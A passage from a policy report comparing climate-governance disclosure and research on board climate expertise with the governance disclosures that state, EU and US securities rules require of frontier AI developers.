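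*First movers on IFRS S1 and S2*, by Black Sun Global, also a consultancy, reports a smaller improvement. More companies now include an index showing where in the annual report each required item appears. If Deloitte was right that companies were describing their boards in one chapter and climate in another, an index should make the governance answers easier to find, though no more informative.

Some governments have relaxed their plans. S&P Global (2026) reports that in June 2026 Brazil's securities regulator replaced its requirement to report under the ISSB's standards with a "comply or explain" approach, and that New Zealand's planned version of IFRS S2 would not become mandatory until 2033. The UK, by contrast, issued its own versions of the standards in February 2026, and according to S&P Global the FCA has proposed making them mandatory for listed companies from January 2027.

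### Whether the answers improve with practice

There is a reasonable case for patience, because the task force published its recommendations only in 2017 and a company's first attempt at any new disclosure is likely to be cautious. By 2023, 19 jurisdictions with close to 60% of the world's economic output had adopted or proposed requirements based on the recommendations. Mandatory reporting makes it harder for companies to skip awkward questions, and regulators who read the answers can send them back. Bingler and co-authors also favored requirements, proposing mandatory disclosure as the remedy for cheap talk.

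Europe's figures fit this argument, particularly its lead on management's role, which is harder to cover with a stock phrase. They do not prove it, because European companies also faced more public and political pressure over climate than companies elsewhere. The FCA's review found that some companies already under a mandatory regime claimed to comply but disclosed very little, so a rule can make companies answer, but getting specific answers also requires someone to read them.

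Investors can do some of that reading. In the TCFD's survey of investment firms and funds, the most common complaint was that the companies they invest in supply too little information. Of the respondents, 93% had implemented the TCFD's recommendations or planned to, so they were unusually interested in the subject. Companies under targeted investor pressure wrote less vaguely, which suggests that a specific question from a large shareholder may help more than another general promise to support disclosure.

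Repeating the disclosure each year could also help. If a company writes that a committee receives quarterly reports and drops the word "quarterly" the next year, a reader who compares the two reports could notice. But a company can just as easily copy last year's paragraph, and the TCFD's software would count it again. To tell whether answers are improving, a researcher would have to follow the same companies over several years and record details such as whether each names a committee, says how often the committee meets on climate, and describes a decision the committee influenced. Among the largest companies, 80% already give some answer about the board, so most of the room for improvement is in what the answers contain.

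## Whether board committees and climate expertise change what companies do

Readers will probably expect a company with a sustainability committee and a climate scientist on its board to pollute less than a company with neither. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by comparing companies with and without such committees and directors. These comparisons are easy to misread because companies choose their own committees and directors.

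### How useless experts can look effective

Suppose an industry has ten companies of equal size. Five clean companies each emit 60 units of carbon dioxide a year, and five dirty ones each emit 100. Suppose also that having a climate expert on the board has no effect on emissions. The clean companies have nothing to be embarrassed about and experts are happy to join them, so four of the five appoint one, compared with only one of the five dirty companies.

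| | With an expert | Without an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Clean companies (60 units each) | 4 | 1 |
| Dirty companies (100 units each) | 1 | 4 |
| Average emissions | 68 | 92 |

The companies with experts emit 26% less on average, even though the experts did nothing to reduce emissions. The companies that appoint experts already differed from the others, which is known as the selection problem.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose investors press the dirty companies to appoint experts, four dirty companies and one clean one do so, and each expert cuts the company's emissions by a tenth. The companies with experts now emit 83 units on average and the others 68. A researcher who compared only these averages could wrongly conclude that experts have no effect or even increase emissions.

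One remedy is to compare each company with itself before and after the appointment. In the first example, no company's emissions changed when its expert arrived, so this comparison would correctly show no effect. The comparison fails when a company appoints an expert because it has already decided to cut emissions. If a new chief executive plans to replace the furnaces and recruits a climate scientist in the same year, emissions might fall from 100 to 70, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the drop to the scientist.

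*Do Directors Drive Corporate Sustainability?* (Iliev and Roth, 2020) describes why it is hard to tell whether directors change what companies do. If a company with green-minded directors later improves, the directors may have pressed for the improvement, or the company may have picked them because it already meant to improve. The most convincing studies therefore look for changes in a board that the company did not choose, such as a director's death or a new law in another country.

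### Committees and climate-linked pay

Committees and pay can affect what a company publishes, which policies it adopts and how much it emits. Evidence about one of these outcomes is a poor guide to the others, because some are much more expensive to change. A steelmaker, for example, can announce an emissions target quickly but may have to replace a furnace to meet it.

In *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?*, Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho (2013) compared the environmental governance of companies in environmentally sensitive industries with their regulatory compliance, pollution prevention and environmental capital spending, and mostly found no relation. On its own, this might only mean that companies set up committees after getting into trouble, which would hide any benefit. But the researchers also interviewed directors, who described environmental governance as a way to protect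 the company from reputational damage and trouble with regulators, and not necessarily as a way to improve environmental performance.

Morrison, Adu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Board Sustainability Committees on Greenhouse Gas Performance*, used 15,876 annual observations of companies in 22 European countries between 2002 and 2022. Many earlier studies had recorded only whether a sustainability committee existed, but Morrison and colleagues also scored its structure, its reporting and its link to executive pay. They found that a higher score was not associated with lower emissions. The paper is inconsistent about whether better committees support sustainability initiatives, since the abstract says they do but the introduction reports no such benefit.

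The same study found that companies with more processes for managing emissions tended to emit more. The researchers take this as a sign that companies use the processes to look responsible. That may be right, but companies with high emissions face the most pressure to set up such processes, so the pattern could appear even if every process reduced emissions.

Homroy and Slechten (2017), in *Do Board Expertise and Networked Boards Affect Environmental Performance?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared each company with itself over time and found that its emissions were lower in the year after it had a board committee covering the environment. They studied 274 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, from 2006 to 2014, and took emissions from a European register of pollution at industrial sites. The share of companies with such a committee rose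 from 41% to 54% over that period.

However, the reduction was very small. In the study, having a committee was associated with roughly 1,000 fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 0.1% of the companies' average emissions of about 1.2 million tonnes. It is surprising that the researchers could detect such a small effect, given how much emissions vary.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Rodrigue and colleagues found some indication that environmental incentives were associated with pollution prevention, the main exception to their negative results. Morrison and colleagues found that executive pay was associated with more processes for managing emissions but not with significantly lower emissions. They also cite earlier research, covering 13 European countries, that found an association between pay and better carbon performance.

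These results may differ because a bonus rewards whatever the board decided to measure. An executive whose bonus depends on completing a climate plan has a reason to complete the plan, but not necessarily to cut emissions. Tarn Cement, the invented company with the specific disclosure, ties a tenth of each executive's bonus to emissions, and that tenth is harder to earn through paperwork. But the other nine tenths presumably reward selling cement, so a reader would need to know what the whole bonus depends on to judge how strong an incentive that tenth provides.

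### Who counts as a climate expert

Before asking whether climate experts make a difference, a researcher has to decide who is one. MSCI, a company that rates other companies for investors, uses a strict definition. In MSCI's *Who’s the Climate Expert on Board?* (2024), analysts read the published biographies of 1,986 directors at 164 companies that an investor alliance had singled out for their high emissions. A director counted as an expert if the biography showed at least one of the following:

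- a senior executive job that required technical climate knowledge
- a professional or graduate qualification in climate change
- a leading role in a climate-related network or campaign group
- work on climate change as a public-sector executive or expert
- an academic post in a climate, clean energy or environmental field
- a senior position in climate or environmental consulting.

MSCI counted 78 directors (4%) as climate experts in August 2024, excluding those whose biographies merely claimed "climate experience". About 35% of the boards had at least one expert, and 11% had more than one. Energy companies had the highest share of the industries MSCI compared, with an expert on 44% of their boards, so experts don't all go to companies that are already clean.

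Homroy and Slechten used a looser definition of environmental experience. They counted independent directors who had held a job whose description included a word such as "environment" or "sustainable", had served on another company's environmental committee, or had won an environmental award. One director of Drax, a power company, qualified because he had sat on such a committee elsewhere. The average board had about eight members, of whom about 1.5, or 18%, qualified.

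The two counts cover different companies and years, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap between 4% and 18%. Homroy and Slechten would count a director who joined a committee with no qualifications and learned little there, while MSCI would not. But MSCI would miss a former plant manager who had cut emissions for twenty years if the biography described the job only as "operations".

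CoBS Insights' *Green Savvy Boards* (2024) describes a stranger measure of boards' environmental expertise. Two of its four parts cover directors' service on social responsibility committees, and the other two cover their seats on the boards of companies in environmentally sensitive industries. A director who had spent a decade on the boards of coal companies would therefore score well on the last two parts.

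Companies make up their own definitions too. Demirtaş, Strenger and Tröger (2024), in *Sustainability Skills Disclosure for Boards*, found that companies' disclosures of sustainability skills were hard to compare because the two countries they examined had no standard definition. They recommend that policymakers write one and enforce it with external audits and government oversight. Without a definition, readers learn very little from a statement like "three of our directors have climate expertise." If companies gave the directors' job titles and dates, readers could apply their own definition.

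### Directors with environmental experience

Homroy and Slechten found that having experienced directors on a board was associated with slightly lower emissions. About two more such directors were associated with 56,000 fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide over six years, less than 1% of what the average company in the study emitted in that time. The reduction was larger when a board had both an experienced director and an environmental committee. The researchers suggest that the effect is small because cutting emissions can mean cutting production, and because some environmental investments take longer than six years to pay off.

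They also examined whether these directors were well connected, on the theory that directors who meet other experts pick up good ideas. Better connections were associated with lower emissions, by 39 tonnes over six years. This result was statistically significant, but the amount is negligible for a company that emits more than a million tonnes a year.

To deal with the selection problem, Homroy and Slechten used the supply of experienced directors in each industry, since a company may appoint one simply because candidates are plentiful, whatever its plans for emissions. The link with lower emissions still held. But they measured supply by counting the experienced directors already on boards in the industry, so their figure partly reflects demand. An industry under pressure over its emissions would probably appoint more of these directors and also cut its emissions, even if the directors contributed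 nothing.

The study's figures also contradict each other. Following 274 companies for nine years can produce at most 2,466 annual observations, but the main results use 3,244. The summary statistics give an average of 1.5 experienced directors per board, but also imply that only 9% of boards had any. These may be presentation errors, but an effect this small needs cleaner data to be convincing.

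### Directors who learned from foreign rules

Iliev and Roth found a cleverer way around the selection problem by studying American companies whose directors also sit on boards abroad. When a foreign country introduces a sustainability rule, those directors have to learn how to follow it, so the American company's board becomes better informed without the company appointing anyone. In 2013, for example, the UK required companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market to report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. An American company gained from this if one of its directors also sat on a British board.

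Iliev and Roth followed 2,860 American companies from 2001 to 2016. *Director Expertise and Corporate Sustainability* (2023), the published version of their study, reports that a board that gained expertise in this way raised its company's sustainability score by 7.1%. A company might have recruited a director with foreign posts because it expected new rules there, so in the 2020 draft they repeated the analysis using only directors who had joined at least three years before the rule. The results did not change.

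This is good evidence that directors affect a company's rating for environmental and social performance, but emissions may not have fallen. Some of the foreign rules were reporting requirements, so the directors may mainly have learned how to report, and a company that reports more could well get a better rating without polluting less. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the draft put it at 4.7%.

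In the draft, however, the environmental improvements came mostly from companies in clean industries, where improving costs less. Companies in dirty industries such as mining improved their social scores instead, which Iliev and Roth treat as some evidence of greenwashing. In the University of Alberta's *Director expertise has a direct impact on corporate sustainability, study shows*, Roth advises outsiders who want a company to change to make sure that its directors have sustainability expertise, "because that translates into change". The draft's results suggest that this advice is less effective in dirty industries, where outsiders most want change.

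Expertise may not have caused the improvement either. A director who has spent a year applying a new emissions rule knows more about emissions, but may also have come to think that emissions matter. The study did not measure directors' attitudes, so it cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of attitude.

### Directors who lived through disasters

Kim, Minton and Williamson (2025), in *Climate Boards*, studied directors who had previously worked for a company headquartered in an American county when a hurricane, flood, wildfire or similar disaster did at least $1 billion of damage there. No company would list this experience as a skill, but in their sample of 2,636 American companies, about a fifth of the directors on the average board had it.

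In this study, one more such director on a board of ten was associated with about 3% lower measured emissions per dollar of sales. It was also associated with a 6% higher likelihood that the board had ultimate responsibility for the company's climate policy, and with a greater likelihood that the company had emissions targets and climate incentives for managers.

The researchers think disasters change what directors care about. The affected directors were more likely than others to be involved with charities, and their companies did not become more profitable, as they might have if the directors had only come to understand climate risk better. The effect also appeared mainly at companies with high emissions, where a director who wanted to help the climate could do the most. Iliev and Roth, however, found environmental gains mostly in clean industries. Both patterns could be real if directors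 use new knowledge where changes cost the company little and act on their values where the harm is greatest, but the disagreement is a reason to be less sure of either.

The effect depended on which committee these directors sat on. It was strongest for members of sustainability committees, where one more affected director per ten was associated with 8% lower emissions per dollar of sales. It also appeared for members of governance and audit committees, but was statistically insignificant for members of risk, finance and pay committees. Kim and colleagues attribute this to those three committees' focus on shareholders. If they are right, the same director may have less effect on emissions at a company that leaves climate to its risk committee. But directors can ask to join a particular committee, so those most interested in climate may have chosen the sustainability committee.

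Kim and colleagues also studied companies that lost a disaster-experienced director to death, a change the companies did not choose. They compared these companies with similar ones that had not, 204 companies in all. After the death, emissions per dollar of sales from a company's own operations rose 16% more than at the matched companies. When they added emissions from purchased energy, the difference was no longer significant. They suggest that supply contracts signed before the death had fixed the emissions from purchased energy.

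Studying directors' deaths addresses the selection problem better than any other method in these studies, but the result still calls for caution. A 16% rise after losing one director is about five times what the 3% figure would suggest, and small samples often produce exaggerated effects. The researchers also did not compare these companies with companies that had lost other kinds of directors. Any director's death may temporarily disrupt a board, so the rise might have had little to do with disasters.

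### Directors with environmental values

Political donations are a more direct measure of what directors care about. Researchers matched about 88,500 directors of American public companies to their campaign donations between 1990 and 2023. They counted a director as green if at least half the money went to candidates whom environmental groups supported, or, under a stricter definition, if all of it did. Only 39% of directors had donated to a candidate, and the researchers counted the rest as not green, so the measure misses environmentalists who gave to no candidate.

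About 26% of companies with five or more green directors reported their emissions to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data, compared with about 3% of companies with none. After the researchers allowed for company size, industry trends and lasting differences between companies, moving from a board with few strictly green directors to one with many raised the predicted chance of reporting from 7.3% to only 8.4%. The two comparisons don't cover quite the same range of boards, but most of the original gap evidently came from other differences between companies that have green directors and those that don't.

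A similar move raised the chance of having a chief sustainability officer from 8.1% to 9.3%. Among 535 of the largest companies, it was associated with a 13.5-percentage-point higher chance of a net-zero commitment, but only under the strict definition. That estimate also did not control for lasting differences between companies in the same way. Having an environmental committee on the board did not make green directors more effective. All of these outcomes are disclosures or policies, so it remains unclear whether the companies emitted less.

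Governance disclosures cover directors' skills but not their values. A director who understands climate science well can still vote to build a gas plant. Requiring directors to state their values probably would not produce useful answers, but a list of their other posts and financial interests would give some indication of what they care about.

### ExxonMobil after the 2021 vote

In the best-known attempt to change an oil company by changing its directors, Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, proposed four new directors for ExxonMobil. According to Fortune (2021), the fund mainly argued that the board was full of former chief executives of large American companies but had nobody with dedicated experience of the energy industry. MSCI notes that both sides accepted that ExxonMobil should be part of the move to a low-carbon economy. They disagreed about whether its existing strategy was enough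 and, more fundamentally, about whether its directors had the experience to oversee a bigger change.

In May 2021, ExxonMobil's shareholders gave Engine No. 1 three of the twelve board seats. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil loses third board seat to activist* describes the winners as a refining industry veteran, a renewables expert and a former US assistant secretary of energy. A career in refining provides expertise in energy but not obviously in climate. The company's returns had been weak for years, and many shareholders may have wanted directors who would run an oil company better.

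Changes at ExxonMobil after the vote may not be due to the new directors, because the company had started to change before they arrived. The threat of losing board seats may have influenced it as much as they did. In the March before the vote, it had announced a low-carbon business with $3 billion of investment through 2025. It had also added three other directors since January, which it acknowledged was a response to shareholder pressure. Axios' *In blow to Exxon management, climate activists install two new board members* (2021) adds that the company had recently set targets for emissions per unit of output, though it had declined to promise carbon neutrality as European oil companies had.

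The later record is no easier to interpret. Analysts quoted by Hart Energy expected the new board to shift billions of dollars of spending, but only over several years, during which oil prices and many other factors would also affect the company. By July 2026 ExxonMobil was challenging a European Union climate rule built around carbon capture, a technology it had promoted, according to SEJ's *Exxon Now Challenges EU Carbon Capture Rule It Used To Promote* (2026). This doesn't prove that the three directors made no difference, because nobody knows what the company would have done without them. They could also have argued for something else and lost by nine votes to three. ExxonMobil's governance disclosures would not show this, since no climate standard requires a company to report how its directors voted.

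Shareholders may find it harder to win a contested board election at ExxonMobil again. In September 2025 the company introduced a programme that lets individual investors give a standing instruction on how to vote their shares. The instruction can cover contested board elections. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-Its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025) reports that individual investors hold nearly 40% of the company's shares and did not vote 75% of those shares at the previous annual meeting. Investors who vote by standing instruction are unlikely to study a challenger's case.

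In October 2026 the SEC published a report on its investigation of the ExxonMobil campaign. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* summarises it as a warning that institutional investors who work together to influence companies could face more scrutiny. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a broader campaign to curb investor activism on climate risks. Disclosing that a board lacks relevant experience is less useful if shareholders are afraid to act on it.

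### One specialist or an informed board

Companies are appointing more specialist directors. *Expert Directors* (Nili and Shapira, 2023) describes how investors, regulators and courts now press companies to add directors for particular subjects, such as cybersecurity, diversity or climate.

The case for a specialist is that a director who has run an emissions programme knows which figures should be in the managers' reports and will notice when one is missing. An outside adviser can answer the board's questions, but directors who know nothing about a subject may not know what to ask. JPMorgan Chase, one of the world's largest banks, could certainly have afforded outside advice, but Homroy and Slechten point out that until 2012 it had nobody with risk expertise on its board's risk committee.

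One argument against appointing specialist directors is that boards have few seats. The average board in the disaster study had ten members, so giving a seat each to specialists in climate, cybersecurity, diversity and AI would fill four of them. When the SEC proposed asking about directors' climate expertise, companies and others objected that each specialist would take a place from someone with other useful skills. A more serious problem is that the other directors may leave the subject to the specialist. The board then depends on one person's judgement, and no other director can tell if that person is wrong, out of date or too friendly with the managers.

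Forvis Mazars' *Sustainability expertise in the boardroom* favours having several directors who know enough about sustainability to challenge a consensus. It also recommends formally assigning one member to argue the opposite case, with the role rotating at each meeting. The firm might hope to train those directors, but its argument is sound, because a sole expert is easy to outvote or ignore. By MSCI's count, few of even the highest-emitting companies have more than one expert.

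There is some evidence that a director's relevant background matters more when the director sits on the committee responsible for the subject, but the donation study found no such benefit. None of the studies compared a specialist director with an outside adviser, although that is often the choice a company faces.

Whether a board needs its own expert probably depends on how quickly it has to decide. Directors considering a new power plant have months to commission and debate an independent study, so a generally informed board with a budget for advice should manage well. A board with only a few days to decide whether to release an AI model may have to rely on what its members already know. It would then need at least one member who can read the test results without help, and others who understand enough to question that member's conclusion.

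## What AI developers must already say about their governance

Three American state laws, a European code of practice and US securities law require frontier AI developers to disclose some information about their governance. The European code comes closest to covering what the TCFD covers about boards and managers, but most of that information goes to a regulator rather than the public. The American rules produce more public documents, but these can leave out the board's role in AI safety.

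### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and to follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, and two of them concern governance. One is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Neither mentions directors. An invented developer might cover both like this:

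> Our safety team reviews every risk assessment before a release, and senior leaders approve the launch. We train staff on this framework and check each year that they follow it.

This answer is arguably enough for California, but readers would not learn whether the directors knew about the launch or who the senior leaders were.

The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The report does not have to name the person who approved the release. The developer sends summaries of the risks from models used inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

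SB 53 has one rule about what directors must be told. The company must give employees who work on the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report a danger or a breach of the law. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. SB 53 is stronger in this respect than climate standards, which only require companies to describe how their boards are informed. But the company doesn't have to tell the public what the directors were told, and directors receive nothing under this rule if no employee files a report.

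California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its handling of catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

Even a small fine gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company promises in its framework that a board committee will review every release, it breaks the law when it skips one review, while a promise of "appropriate oversight" is much harder to break. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking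 SB 53 by releasing models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident it complies.

That framework is also less specific about governance than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the older policy makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The newer framework leaves this out. OpenAI calls the older policy the foundation of its approach and may only have wanted a shorter document for regulators. But the more precise commitments are now outside the document OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53. The ban on false statements would still apply to them, but the ban is harder to enforce than a direct duty to follow the framework.

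A developer can change its governance practices at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned it with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), covers almost the same ten subjects as the California law. But a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, whereas in California it describes how it "approaches" them. The invented developer's two sentences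 would therefore be riskier in New York.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement about their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. This helps the regulator see who may be able to influence the choice of directors, but it covers the directors' own interests only if they are large owners. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so many will have nobody to list. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed, but it doesn't have to publish who owns them.

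New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state has no whistleblower provisions for AI developers, so it has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines most of these rules. It includes California's ten subjects and quarterly reports to directors, and New York's ownership statement and maximum penalties. The ownership statement is due from 1 January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

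Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to covering decision authority. An auditor who reads "empowerment" strictly would check whether the head of safety can block a model's release or can only object to it. But the act does not define internal controls, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, so an auditor could check only that the company has a head of safety. "Senior personnel" also may not include directors.

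The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's copy can also be redacted, so a regulator may not see what the auditor wrote about a sensitive decision.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing these obligations on 2 August 2026. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies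 that have not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, can still be fined if they break the act.

Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides the work into four parts and describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough:

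- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership**, which means managing the risk, belongs to the executives who run research or products.
- **Support and monitoring**, including risk assessments, belongs to at least one executive who does not run research or products.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who advises the board or independent body on whether the whole system is adequate.

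Oversight and ownership roughly match the TCFD's requests about the board and management, but the other two parts go further. A company could follow the TCFD's guidance and report that its head of research manages the risk, assesses it and reassures the board about it. The code's model arrangement would also let the head of research manage the risk, but a different executive would have to monitor it.

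The code also requires a company's governing bodies to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that can't get computing time to test a model can hardly tell the board whether the model is dangerous. The climate standards have no equivalent requirement.

But the code has gaps that the TCFD's guidance does not. It doesn't specify how often the overseeing body should receive information, and that body need not be part of the board. The code's glossary defines "independent external" but not "independent", so a company might argue that a council of its own managers is independent. The code forbids signatories from proceeding with a model unless the risks are acceptable, but doesn't specify who must decide whether they are.

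The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives most of the information. A signatory must give the Office a framework describing how the company allocates responsibility. By the time the company puts a model on the market, it must normally also give the Office a report explaining how it decided to go ahead. The company can redact that report only where national security laws require it.

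The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A model report summary has to cover the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but not how the company made its decision. A framework summary has no required contents, so a company could leave out any mention of its board. California's SB 53 partly makes up for this. OpenAI wrote a single framework for both regimes, and the California law requires it to be public.

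The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared developers' published policies with the code. xAI's policy identified no oversight body. Meta's left release decisions to a "leadership team" without making clear who was on it. The institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Some of these policies have changed since, and a company may tell the AI Office more than it publishes. But at the time, a reader could not have used these documents to check whether the companies met the code's standard.

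### US securities law

Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are listed in the United States, so they must follow the SEC's disclosure rules. Anthropic's prospectus falls under the rules for initial public offerings. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain.

In the statement it sends shareholders before its annual meeting, a listed company must describe the board's role in overseeing risk. Item 407(h) of the SEC's Regulation S-K has required this since 2010. The rule doesn't single out any risk, so a company can describe how its audit committee reviews financial and legal risks without mentioning AI.

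The SEC's rules require more detail about individual directors. The company must state the experience or skills that led it to conclude that each director should serve. It must also disclose which directors are independent, how many shares each director owns, and any large transactions between directors and the company. These disclosures would help a reader spot a director who runs one of the developer's big customers. However, the company chooses which skills to mention, and it does not have to disclose that no director understands AI safety.

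The rules on committees mainly cover audit, pay and nominations. A company must name these committees' members, report how often they met, and say whether their charters are on its website. It does not have to disclose this for a safety committee, although many companies publish all their committee charters.

The SEC already requires cybersecurity disclosures much like the governance disclosures the TCFD recommends for climate. Since late 2023, a listed company's annual report has had to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity threats, name any responsible committee and explain how the board or committee learns about them. The company must also describe which managers handle these threats, what expertise they have and whether they report to the board. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems, such as the theft of a model, but not the danger that the model will help someone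 attack another company. The SEC could extend these requirements to AI with very little new drafting.

In its prospectus and annual reports, a company must also warn investors about material risks. A developer can write several pages about how its models might cause a catastrophe without naming anyone responsible for preventing one. A prospectus must include directors' backgrounds and executives' pay, but the rules on disclosing the board's role in risk oversight and on cybersecurity governance apply only after the company lists.

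Investors can sue over materially false statements, and the SEC can seek penalties. The damages can be far larger than the fines under the state laws, so companies have good reason to take these documents seriously.

### Voluntary reports and Congress

In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers, based on a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part, and the OECD published answers from 20 organisations in the first round.

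The governance questions cover how an organisation builds AI risk management into its governance, when it updates its policies, and how it trains staff and records incidents. None of them is specifically about directors. A developer can answer by describing an internal review process, much as the invented developer did for California. The answers are public, but the OECD does not check them, and there is no penalty for a poor answer.

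Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to federal law where the two conflict. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. Developers would have to hand over information such as code, training data and model weights on request, but the bill would not require them to describe how their boards oversee risk.

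### Coverage of the seven disclosure items

The table compares these regimes with the seven items a full governance disclosure for an AI developer would contain. "Regulator" means the company must give the information to the EU's AI Office but does not have to publish it.

| Item | California and New York | Illinois | EU code | US securities law | OECD questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overseeing body, its members and their interests | No | No | Regulator: the body, but not its members' interests | Public: directors and main committees, but not who oversees AI | No |
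| 2. What it is told, by whom and how often | No | No | Regulator: who provides assurance, but not how often | Public: cybersecurity only | No |
| 3. Decisions it considers beforehand | Public: how the company reviews risk before release, but not the board's part | Same as California | Regulator: how the company decided to proceed | No | No |
| 4. Expertise, staff and budget | No | No | A duty to provide resources, but no clear duty to disclose them | Public: directors' skills only | No |
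| 5. Responsible managers, reporting lines and pay | Public: "governance practices", in whatever detail the company chooses | Public: the auditor's assessment of senior staff, with redactions | Regulator: roles, but not pay | Public: top executives' pay, but not their safety duties | Public: a general description |
| 6. Decision authority | No | Public: perhaps, under "empowerment" | Regulator: perhaps, in the account of a decision | No | No |
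| 7. Record of that authority being used | No | No | Regulator: key decisions, on request | No | No |

None of these regimes clearly requires a developer to publish which releases its board considers beforehand, who can stop one, or whether anyone ever has. They also don't require developers to publish the overseeing body's staff and budget. The AI Office can ask to see a signatory's key decisions, but signatories must file model reports only for models that reach the market, so a company would not have to file one for a model that a committee blocked completely.

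OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware go further on decision authority, but they bind only OpenAI. New York could close the gaps for every large developer operating there without new legislation. Its law allows the new office to consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so the office could require developers to name who can stop a release.

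## Drafting a board oversight disclosure for an AI developer

A developer can borrow much of the format of climate reporting to describe its board's oversight of severe risks. *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023) argued for overseeing AI as part of environmental, social and governance reporting. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) follows the TCFD most closely. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, released it as a draft for testing in July 2026. The draft keeps the four parts of climate reporting and both governance requests, replacing climate with AI. It also adds some good questions, such as whether the board signs off on AI risk assessments and where "ultimate authority" over AI lies. But it is meant for any company that develops or uses AI, including banks and hospitals, so a frontier developer could answer every governance prompt without mentioning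 a model release.

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, start from the SEC's cybersecurity rule instead. They propose that listed companies include a section on AI in their annual reports, covering which directors and managers are accountable, and promptly report any AI incident that has a meaningful effect on the business. However, a model that mainly endangered outsiders might never trigger an incident report. They also classified the tone of about 7,400 company filings that mentioned AI. Two thirds were positive and safety rarely came up, so companies probably won't volunteer bad news. The SEC may not adopt the proposal. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as satisfied that investors can rely on existing rules.

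### Five decisions to track

A developer's decisions about training, internal use, release, incident response and changes to its safety framework can affect the risk from its models. The company can record the date of each decision.

| Decision | Date to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The day the run begins | It commits the money and creates a model that someone could steal or misuse |
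| Using a model internally | The first day that people beyond the team testing it can use it, or that it can act on the company's systems | A model can cause harm before its release |
| Releasing a model | The first day that anyone outside the company can use it, including trial customers | The company loses much of its control over how people use it |
| Responding to an incident | The day the company decides to restrict a model, keep it running or restart it | A hasty restart can repeat the harm |
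| Changing the safety framework | The day the new version takes effect | A weaker threshold can affect every later release |

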